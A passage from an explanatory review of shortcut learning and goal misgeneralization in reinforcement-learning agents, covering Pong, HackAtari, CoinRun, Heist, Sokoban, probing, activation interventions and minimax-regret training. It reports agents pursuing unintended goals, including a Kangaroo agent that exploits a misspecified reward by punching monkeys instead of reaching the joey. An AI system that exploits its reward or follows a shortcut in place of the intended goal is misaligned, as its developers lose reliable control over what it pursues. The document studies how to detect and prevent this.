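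In one situation, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the researchers concluded that the agent largely ignored the ball. In the paper's first version, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) claimed only that it ignored the ball "at least to a certain degree". This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the printed part of the tree also tests the distance to the ball several times. The tree therefore uses both the ball and the opponent's paddle, and the opponent has more influence than expected. The researchers suggest that the agent may prefer the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue.

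They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. On the original game, the image-based agents averaged 16.4 and the concept-based agents 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, fell by a similar amount.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again solved the problem. The new concept-based agents averaged 17.5 on the original game, slightly more than before, and could also play when the opponent was hidden. The ball's position is therefore enough to play well, and the earlier agents had relied on the opponent without needing to.

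The first agents may have given the ball some weight despite the collapse. They never saw an image without an opponent in training, so hiding the opponent could disrupt a network in other ways. An agent that weighs both cues could also miss nearly every ball if one disappeared. A gentler test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for this version.

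| Player | Original Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 (a variant of DQN) | 5 | −13 |
| M-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (an actor-critic method with a different network) | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, given object positions instead of an image | 19 | −20 |
| Concept-based agent with a decision tree | 16 | 17 |
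| Human volunteers | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Most of the agents did badly even though they could see both the ball and the opponent, which is good evidence that they relied on the opponent's movement. The score of the agent that received object positions fell the most, so a list of named objects doesn't prevent a shortcut if it includes the misleading object. The concept-based agent kept its score, as expected, since it can't see the opponent. IMPALA's score fell only a little, although it had played less well to begin with, so training on ordinary Pong doesn't always produce a strong dependence on the opponent.

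Several agents still did somewhat better than random play. They may have given the ball some weight, or they may have returned only the flat shots, where the opponent's last position is still a good guide. To estimate the ball's weight, w, a tester could draw the opponent's paddle a fixed distance from its normal position. If the agent aims for a weighted average of the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, moving the opponent's paddle by 20 pixels should move the agent's by (1 − w) × 20. A shift of 14 pixels would then imply that w = 0.3. Hiding or freezing the opponent can't provide this estimate, because neither varies the cue by a controlled amount.

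### HackAtari: simpler games and lower scores

The standing opponent is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on over 30 Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues create them by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. Most variations change colours or make the game easier, for example by removing enemies or stopping traffic. If an agent does worse in an easier game, the cause can't be that the new version demands more skill.

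Researchers tested agents, without further training, on 17 games with one to four variations each. The image-based agents used DQN, its three variants, PPO and IMPALA, and several other agents received some form of object information. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, the average score fell by 1.0 to 1.4 for PPO, DQN and the DQN variants, by 0.5 for IMPALA, and by 0.2 for the concept-based agents.

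For comparison, 128 volunteers each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Their scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. The table gives average scores for two of the algorithms and the volunteers.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Volunteers |
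| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The comparison favours the volunteers. They always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and could learn while playing it, whereas the agents' parameters were frozen. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In Pong, they averaged −12 against the standing opponent, not far above the −15 of DQN and PPO. The scores support the claim that the variations are easier for people, but they don't show that a beginner who had as little opportunity to learn as an agent would always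 adapt better.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A lower score shows that an agent depended on something that changed, but identifying the shortcut takes more evidence. In Pong, that evidence is that the agents fail when the opponent's movement no longer predicts the ball's position.

In Breakout, the PPO agent failed when the paddle and ball turned red, but it scored 413 when the blocks did. The problem is therefore the appearance of the paddle and ball. A version of the agent that saw objects as plain shapes without colour scored 259 before the change and 256 after it. But an agent that can no longer recognise the ball has lost competence, which doesn't show that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

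The failure in Kangaroo has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues noted in the concept-bottleneck paper that punching monkeys earns more points in total than reaching the joey. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys scores nothing when they are gone. The reward encouraged this behavior, so the problem is a misspecified reward rather than a shortcut that the reward failed to rule out.

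Other failures are harder to explain. The PPO agent scored 8 in Freeway when all the cars stopped, but 39 in another version with stopped cars. Stopped traffic alone therefore doesn't explain the low score, and the scores don't show what does. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by 3 pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475 but had a much smaller effect on the PPO agent's. The DQN agent may have memorised positions or timings, but a tester would have to vary these separately to find out.

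### Removing features before deployment

HackAtari usually changes a whole game, so an agent that relies on a shortcut in only a few situations may lose little of its average score. ReCCoVER, an algorithm for detecting spurious dependence before deployment, instead focuses on selected states. In those states, it removes features the agent uses and tests the agent without them in alternative environments, where the usual relationships between features no longer hold.

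In Pong, a tester could apply the idea to moments when the ball is approaching the agent, comparing a version of the policy that uses both the ball and the opponent with one that uses only the ball. The two might return equally many shots in ordinary play. If the ball-only version does better once the opponent stops tracking the ball, the tester has found both the harmful feature and the situation in which it matters. This would be particularly useful for testing a switch, which may follow the shortcut only in certain states.

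The approach requires testers to remove features separately and to know which links between features to break. A tester can remove "opponent's height" from a list of numbers in one step, but in an image the same information is spread over many pixels. If nobody suspects that two features are linked, testers may never try an environment that separates them.

### Policies written as decision trees

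A decision tree lets a tester read the policy instead of inferring it from experiments. SYMPOL trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning, while the concept-based Pong agents learned with a neural network, which the researchers later converted into a tree. If an agent must reach a goal in a grid and no test in its tree refers to the goal's position, or to anything calculated from it, moving the goal can't affect the agent's actions. The tester can see this in the tree without building situations that distinguish the intended task from the shortcut.

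Trees show switches particularly clearly. For example, a Pong tree might first test whether the ball is on the agent's half of the screen. If it is, the tree compares the agent's height with the ball's, and otherwise with the opponent's. The first test is the gate g(s), and the tester can count how often play reaches each branch. A blend is harder to read because each test usually compares one quantity with a threshold, so a tree can only approximate a weighted average through a long series of tests on the ball and the opponent in turn. The resulting tree can look like a complicated switch even if the original network always weighed both cues.

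Converting a network into a tree can also change which cue the agent appears to rely on. The heights of the ball and the opponent are so closely correlated that a tree could use either and imitate the network almost equally well in ordinary play. The tree describes the agent exactly only if the tree itself chooses the actions. Otherwise, it is a hypothesis about the original network that needs to be tested, for example by hiding the opponent.

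The loss in performance varies by game. In the comparison by Delfosse and colleagues, the concept-based agents with trees did about as well as image-based PPO agents, or better, on nine Atari games after 20 million frames of training. But that is a short training run, and the image-based agents did much better in some games under an older version of the test settings. In Kangaroo, they scored 13,297 under the older settings and 790 under the newer ones. The concept-based agents, tested only under the newer settings, scored 4,050.

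The gap is wider in some of the HackAtari results. On the unmodified games, the concept-based agent scored 16 in Pong and 30 in Freeway, close to PPO's 18 and 31. In Breakout it scored 21 to PPO's 391, and in Ms. Pac-Man 3,620 to PPO's 7,225. These agents came from different training runs, so not all of the difference is due to making the agent readable.

Readable policies are also limited to problems that people can describe in advance, because someone has to supply the objects and the formulas for their relations. When Delfosse and colleagues left out the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. Neural networks given the same objects did noticeably worse in only one, because they could work out the relations themselves. Distances between objects are not enough for a maze, where the agent needs to know which paths are open. The researchers name Ms. Pac-Man as a game that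 would require further concepts like this.

### Equal attributions from different mixtures

For an agent without readable rules, attribution can show that both the task and a shortcut influence an output. However, a small calculation shows that the sizes of the attributions don't always match the weights with which the agent mixes the two.

Suppose a CoinRun critic has two inputs: c, which is 1 if the coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and e, which is 1 if the end wall is visible and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin and the wall always appear together. The table shows three ways the critic could combine the inputs. All three estimate 1 when the coin and wall are both visible and 0 when neither is.

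| How the critic combines the inputs | Formula | Attribution to coin and wall | Estimate with the wall but no coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blend with equal weights | 0.5c + 0.5e | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch: uses the coin if visible, otherwise the wall | c + (1 − c)e | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs both | c × e | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients divides the estimate equally between the coin and the wall in all three cases. In the switch, for example, the gradient for the coin is 1 − e, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the path from the baseline and so averages 0.5. The gradient for the wall is 1 − c, which has the same average. But removing the coin halves the estimate in the blend, leaves it unchanged in the switch and reduces it to zero in the third case.

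The plain gradient at the actual input distinguishes these three formulas. It is 0.5 for each input in the blend, 0 for each in the switch and 1 for each in the third case. But it would be misleading on its own, since a tester who saw zeros for the switch might conclude that neither input matters. In a real network, the coin and the wall are also patterns of many pixels, and the effect of a small change to one pixel is a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole object.

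Comparing maps from many situations can help if the coin and the wall sometimes appear separately. An agent that switches between them might respond to the coin in some frames and the wall in others, while an agent that blends them would respond to whichever is visible, with a smaller change for each. But an object can be important on a map either because the agent steers by it or because it determines what the agent steers by. To tell these apart, the tester has to move the object and see whether the agent follows it or starts following something else.

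## What the agent's activations encode and what it uses

When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its activations may not encode the coin's position, or they may encode it without the agent using it. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second it already has the information that the intended task requires, which could make it easier to retrain. Attribution doesn't distinguish the two cases, so researchers use probes to test whether the activations encode the position and activation interventions to test whether the agent uses it.

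### How to train and check a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a layer of a CoinRun network encodes the coin's position relative to the agent: to the left, to the right or off the screen. The tester runs the agent and records, for each frame, the layer's activations g and the correct answer, which the game program supplies. A linear probe has one list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and calculates a score

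l_k = w_k · g

by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, so the agent itself doesn't change. Testers usually keep probes small and linear, because a large probe could work out the answer for itself from activations that contain little more than a copy of the image.

The tester should then score the probe on frames from levels that were not used to train it. Neighbouring frames of one level are nearly identical, so a probe tested on the levels it was trained on could do well by memorising them. The score also has to account for how common each answer is. If the coin is off the screen in 90% of frames, a probe that always answers "off the screen" is right 90% of the time.

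A probe's high score on held-out levels still needs to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw image. If it does equally well, the tester has learned nothing about what the network computes. Another is a probe trained on the activations of an untrained network with random parameters, which also passes on much of its input in scrambled form. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) plotted the activations of networks that control an agent picking up an object. An untrained network that received compact codes instead of images showed about as much structure as a trained one. An untrained network that received full images did not, so the baseline depends on the form of the input.

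A probe can also learn a shortcut. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is beside the end wall, so a probe for the coin can succeed by detecting the wall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, describes this as a general weakness of probes, which may detect something that is merely correlated with the fact in question. Testing the probe, like testing the agent, therefore requires levels where the coin has been moved.

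### Why decoding doesn't show use

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three activations: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output copies only the second activation. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first activation, but changing that activation from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

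The output depends on i + j, but only through the second activation. Because an intervention tests only the activations it changes, a tester who intervened on the first activation and saw no effect could make the opposite mistake and conclude that i + j doesn't matter to the network.

Mismatches like these also occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, activations for the parts of the image containing objects influenced the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from those activations accurately, but they no longer influenced the output. A plausible explanation is that the network had by then copied the count to the place from which it produces its answer.

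For an agent that usually runs right, there are four possible combinations.

| Can a probe read the coin's position? | Does the position affect the agent's actions? | What this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The agent is a mixture, if the tendency to go right also affects its actions |
| Yes | No | Its choices follow the shortcut alone, but further training could build on information that is already there |
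| No | Yes | The agent is a mixture, and the probe missed the information |
| No | No | Its choices follow the shortcut alone, and further training may first have to teach the network to detect the coin |

If the coin's position affects the agent's actions but the probe can't read it, the probe has missed something, because a network can't respond to the coin unless some of its activations depend on it. The tester may have probed the wrong layer, used too simple a probe or trained it on too few examples, or the information may be spread over several places when the probe reads only one. A finding that the agent doesn't use the position can also be wrong if the tests cover too few situations. For example, an agent might use the coin's position only when the coin is very close, and a tester who never placed the coin that close would conclude that the agent doesn't use it.

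To find out which encoded information a network uses, a tester has to change the activations. Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe found and measures how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that the researchers who introduced this method found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it. A tester can also replace the information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. Changing the activations that encode the board shifted the predicted moves to ones that were legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a drop in performance would be, since damage to almost any part of a network can make it perform worse.

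### A CoinRun agent that may not represent the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suggest that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which would put the agent in the last row of the table. They came to this while studying whether an agent can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent with PPO on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and at any step it could take the expert's action instead of its own.

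At first, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. The researchers then applied an anomaly detector to the activations in the agent's penultimate layer to measure how far each observation differed from those in training. They found no correlation between the agent's requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle. Asking at random moments worked about as well as using the detector, and better than asking when uncertain.

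The main evidence comes from two help-seeking policies that Trinh and colleagues trained directly on the levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies choose between the agent's action and the expert's. The policy that received the raw image chose the expert's action 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the activations of the agent's penultimate layer chose the expert's action 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it. It tended to do so near ledges. Many of the coins in these levels lay on ledges, so a policy that had no information about coins could still do well by using the expert's actions there.

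This is suggestive, but Trinh and colleagues did not train a probe to read the coin's position. The help-seeking policies learned to earn reward, and both did far better than every earlier method. The ledge strategy earned so much reward that the second policy had little to gain from extracting a faint signal about the coin. Its behaviour therefore does not show that the activations lack this signal, because they could contain information that the policy does not use.

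The two rates for the second policy also differ by more than a factor of two. If its input contained nothing related to the coin, the difference must come from something else, such as fewer ledges in the frames with a coin. That may well be the reason, and the tester could check by erasing the coin from those frames and seeing whether the policy's rate of asking changes. The penultimate layer is also close to the agent's final choice of action, so an earlier layer might encode the coin even if later layers discard that information.

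By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. This suggests that the coin influenced the agent, which would require its network to encode the coin somewhere. Langosco and colleagues also calculated the gradient of their critic's estimate with respect to the image, and the resulting maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This suggests that the critic, which shares its image-processing layers with the actor, responded weakly to the coin.

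An earlier analysis from the same project looked for coin features in a CoinRun network. With coins always at the end of the level, one feature clearly responded to coins. With moved coins, several features responded to coins, but they also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. A commenter noted that a coin could lose influence on the critic because the early layers activate the coin feature less or because the later layers give it less weight. In the first case, the network encodes the coin less well in new places, and in the second, it encodes the coin but uses it less.

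Both conclusions could be correct, since Trinh and colleagues trained their own agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change which features an agent relies on. But neither conclusion is secure, because the behavioural difference has other possible explanations and the help-seeking policies are an indirect test. The evidence supports the claim that an agent trained with the coin always at the end has little usable information about the coin in its penultimate layer, which is weaker than "not at all". Probes at every layer of both agents, trained on levels with moved coins and compared with probes of an untrained network, would show whether the agents differ.

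### An agent that collects keys in a fixed order

In the game Heist, an agent has to reach a gem behind up to three locks. The locks force it to collect a blue key first, then a green one, then a red one. During training, an agent that seeks the gem and collects keys only as needed behaves the same as one that has learned the order of the colours. One researcher removed the locks and put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

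The researcher trained linear probes to read the agent's current target and the direction it should move. The network was small, with convolutional layers ("conv") followed by fully connected layers ("fc"), in which each activation can depend on the whole preceding layer.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
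| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researcher interprets this as the network first identifying the target and then working out how to get there. But in a level with locks, the target is always the first key that the agent hasn't collected, so a probe could reach 99.3% using only information about which keys are left, even if the layer did not encode a choice among them. The mazes without locks could distinguish these possibilities. In the roughly 7% of cases where the agent does not take the blue key first, the probe should predict the object the agent goes on to take if it relies on the agent's choice, but should still predict the blue key if it relies only on which keys remain.

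The low scores in conv1a and fc3 also need careful interpretation, because the probe may have missed information that the network had. In conv1a, five individual channels each detect the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, yet the probe of the whole layer reached only 20% for the target. In fc3, the probe predicted the direction no better than chance, although the agent was still navigating competently.

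The researcher tested how the network represents different objects by having the agent walk through a T-shaped maze and recording its activations at each step with each of the four objects in turn at the same spot. The maze agent that seeks cheese has channels that track the cheese, but in this agent the same channels responded to all four objects, with a different activation level for each. The activation levels for the four objects rose and fell together along the route, with average correlations of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

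If the level of activation encodes the target, adding a constant to every activation in a layer might change the target. In conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and an offset of −5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. In conv2a, however, a positive offset of +0.3 led to the red key (75%). The researcher found it hard to predict which offset would lead to which object.

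Some channels have strongly negative values in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one level, the average of one such channel rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. In a second intervention, the researcher clamped the activations in three arms of the cross-shaped maze to zero. The agent went to the fourth arm in every test, although all four arms remained open. Clamping kept the agent out of an arm regardless of which object was in it, and clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to do this.

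The researcher cautions that the offsets put the network into states that do not occur in normal play, so they may work through a mechanism the agent doesn't normally use. Edits to a single channel at a single location have the same problem, because most of those that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Clamping to zero is better evidence because zero is within the normal range. Most of the results also come from one saved copy of one small network, although the negative regions appeared in other copies too.

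Clamping shows that the agent uses these signals to decide where to go, but not why it normally prioritizes the blue key over the gem. A value near zero usually means that nothing is left to collect in that area, so clamping three arms may just hide three of the four objects from the agent, as subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese, and leave the agent's priorities unchanged.

### From a probe to evidence of use in Sokoban

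A more complete argument combines a probe, controls, an intervention and a record of how the information emerged in training. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did all of this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. They asked whether the agent plans ahead, even though model-free training never gave it an explicit model of the game. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations per grid square, and updates them three times before each move.

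The researchers chose two facts that a plan should contain about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The observation doesn't contain these facts because they concern the future.

A probe for one square received only the 32 activations at that square, so it had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 attempts and tested them on 1,000 attempts at levels from a separate set. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used the macro F1 score, which measures how well a probe finds each answer without false alarms and counts all five answers equally. The probes scored far higher than probes of the raw observation. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes' scores improved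 with each further update, as expected if the agent was refining a plan.

For the intervention, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weights. To make a square's activations g encode a particular answer k, they added the weights for that answer:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They call these "shortcut" levels, where "shortcut" means only a shorter path. The agent normally took the shorter option. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

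| Layer | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes succeeded more often than the random probes in every layer, but the random probes' results varied widely. In layer 3, their success rates for the agent's path averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points over five probes, so at least one must have redirected the agent in more than two-thirds of the levels. A random probe may succeed just by disturbing the short path enough that the agent avoids it, which leaves only the long path. The layer 3 result for the box's route is the most convincing, because random probes almost never produced that route.

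This control tests whether the direction of the added vector matters. It doesn't replace a probe of an untrained network, which would test whether training created the information. Bush and colleagues addressed that question by probing copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Extra time before the first move also produced a larger increase in levels solved for copies with higher probe scores. This correlation would be weak evidence by itself because many abilities improve together early in training, but it agrees with the results of the interventions.

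In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network's weights. They found channels in which a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box there in a particular direction. The filters that connect these channels extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form. An intervention can show that the network uses this information, but tracing the weights also explains how.

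*Searching for Goals* reports a negative result from the same approach, applied to an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game with many possible subgoals. Probes of the agent's activations predicted its likely subgoals accurately, but so did probes of the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and possessions usually make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Without these two tests, the probes' high accuracy would have looked like evidence that they had found a goal.

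The agent may still have goals, because its weights could favour certain actions in certain situations without any activation that stands for "the current goal". The researchers also trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transferred the most-changed weights to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights made it perform as well as the copy on the new task. They consider this inconclusive, since the additional training might only have strengthened existing reactions.

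The Sokoban agent hadn't learned a mixture, but a tester could apply the same steps to a CoinRun agent. The tester would train probes for the coin's position in levels with moved coins and compare them with probes trained on the raw image and on an untrained network. The tester would then add the probe's weights for "coin to the left" to the agent's activations while the real coin is to the right. If the agent turned back in some levels and kept running right in others, both the coin and the shortcut would be influencing its actions, and the tester could look for what distinguishes the two groups of levels.

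### What recurrent agents store about the current task

Unlike the CoinRun and maze agents, a recurrent agent can also use what it has stored from earlier steps. In recurrent meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks and has to find out by acting which one it is in. Ideally, it does this by keeping a belief state. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) defines the relevant part of this state as the probability of each possible task, given the agent's experience so far.

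Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested whether a recurrent agent's memory stores a belief about the task. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with one whose memory they erased after every episode, but which received the task's identity as an input from the second episode on. If the first agent's memory stores such a belief, the two should behave alike.

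In the first experiment, one of two levers always gave 1 point and the other never did. Both agents chose at random once and then picked the rewarded lever for the remaining nine episodes, averaging 9.5 points out of 10. In the second experiment, both searched a corridor for a goal at one of its ends, then went straight to it in the next episode. Their learning curves were also similar over 20 training runs.

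These results are consistent with the agent keeping a belief state, but each experiment had only two tasks and the first episode always revealed which one the agent was in, so its memory needed to hold only one yes-or-no answer. Alver and Precup also inferred the belief from behaviour, not from the activations. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) provides more direct evidence. It reports that trained recurrent agents behave almost indistinguishably from an ideal agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that the internal states of the two have approximately the same structure.

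In a recurrent agent, the gate of a switch can therefore depend on the past as well as the current observation. An agent might run right if it found the coin at the right-hand end of the last three levels, but search for the coin if it recently found one in a side passage. It could make either choice in identical levels, so a tester who ignored its history might mistake the switch for randomness or a blend. To find such a gate, the tester would have to vary the earlier levels too, probe the agent's memory for what happened in them, and change that part of the memory to see whether the agent switches.

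## How training determines the mixture

Training can weaken a shortcut only in situations where following it loses reward. How much of the shortcut an agent keeps therefore depends on how often these situations occur in training and how much reward the shortcut loses in them. It can also depend on what the agent learned before encountering these situations.

### How often the shortcut has to fail

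Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place instead of at the end. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of their 100,000 levels ran past the coin in test levels much less often than agents trained with it always at the end, and agents trained with larger shares did so even less.

The maze agents' habit of going to the top right corner was more persistent. The same team trained agents in mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around that corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. (These are presumably side lengths, since the agents that Mini and colleagues later studied had regions of up to 15 by 15 squares.) Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which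 somewhat surprised the team.

With a 5 by 5 region, the cheese is away from the extreme corner in most training mazes, not just 2% of them. The habit of heading for the top right before turning towards the cheese can survive because training discounted later reward by a factor of only 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour reduced the return by about 1%. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin may get nothing at all. The share of distinguishing levels therefore means little without knowing what the shortcut is and how much it reduces the return.

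### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about which policies training can end with. The first is the result that a shortcut can survive training if the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance ε. In symbols, with V(π; Λ) for the average return of a policy π over a distribution of levels Λ, some policy then satisfies

V(π; training) ≥ max V(training) − ε

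and pursues the shortcut optimally in deployment, where

V(π; deployment) < max V(deployment) − βC

Here β is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing, and C is an amount of return that an agent can lose in each of those levels by pursuing the shortcut optimally.

The same condition limits how often an agent that has learned a mixture can follow the shortcut. If the agent follows it in a share q of the distinguishing levels and loses a full unit each time, its average loss is αq, so it passes when q ≤ ε/α. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, any q passes if 1% of the levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), but q can be at most 0.5 if 2% are and 0.1 if 10% are. The limit therefore falls gradually as the share of distinguishing levels rises, although training may produce an agent well below it.

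The second theorem concerns training that judges a policy by its worst levels instead of its average. The regret of a policy in a level θ is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return there:

G(π; θ) = max V(θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, while the policy learns to make that greatest regret as small as possible. If a policy earns the full return in 999 of 1,000 levels and falls 1 unit short in the other, its average regret is only 0.001. But the adversary chooses only the level where the policy fails, and the regret there is 1.

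If training ends with a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for any mix of levels in deployment,

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(deployment) − ε

The proof uses the fact that the policy can see which level it is in. One policy could therefore act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level that the adversary could have chosen. Deployment uses levels from the same set, so the average loss there is also at most ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best for every possible mix of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

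With ε = 0.01, an agent with a slight mixture could still pass. If it followed the shortcut at random in one attempt out of a hundred, it would lose at most 0.01 reward on average in any level. An agent could also keep a shortcut that never reduces its reward.

The guarantee doesn't require developers to know what the shortcut is, but they must be able to train the agent in levels that distinguish the shortcut from the intended task, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, so that every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. Minimax training then gives the agent no incentive to remove a regret of 0.4 that a shortcut causes in another level. A refined version of the objective can address this problem.

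Maximizing the lowest return, another common way to prepare for the worst case, doesn't give the same protection. If some mazes are unsolvable, every policy's lowest return is zero, and an adversary that looks for low returns can choose those mazes. An adversary that looks for high regret ignores them, because no policy could do better there.

### Where regret-based training succeeded and failed

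Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three grid games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on them. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random from the mix, needed a fairly large share of distinguishing levels to teach the intended task.

| Game | Shortcut | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
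| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Usually 3 keys and 10 chests, sometimes 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Two of these shares are well above the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. But the experiments used different measures of failure: average return in the grid games, and how often the agent ran past the coin in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, whereas Langosco and colleagues claim only that it helped greatly. The results don't support any single percentage as a safe minimum.

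The team tested two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high. It alternates between sampling new levels from the ordinary mix, to look for more to store, and training the agent on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions in which the agent's regret is high.

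Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact best return with a graph algorithm written for each game.

In the corner maze, ordinary training failed when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing, but both methods produced agents that went to the cheese, with either estimate. ACCEL with exact regrets succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. In nearly all cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the ordinary mix, as the theory predicts.

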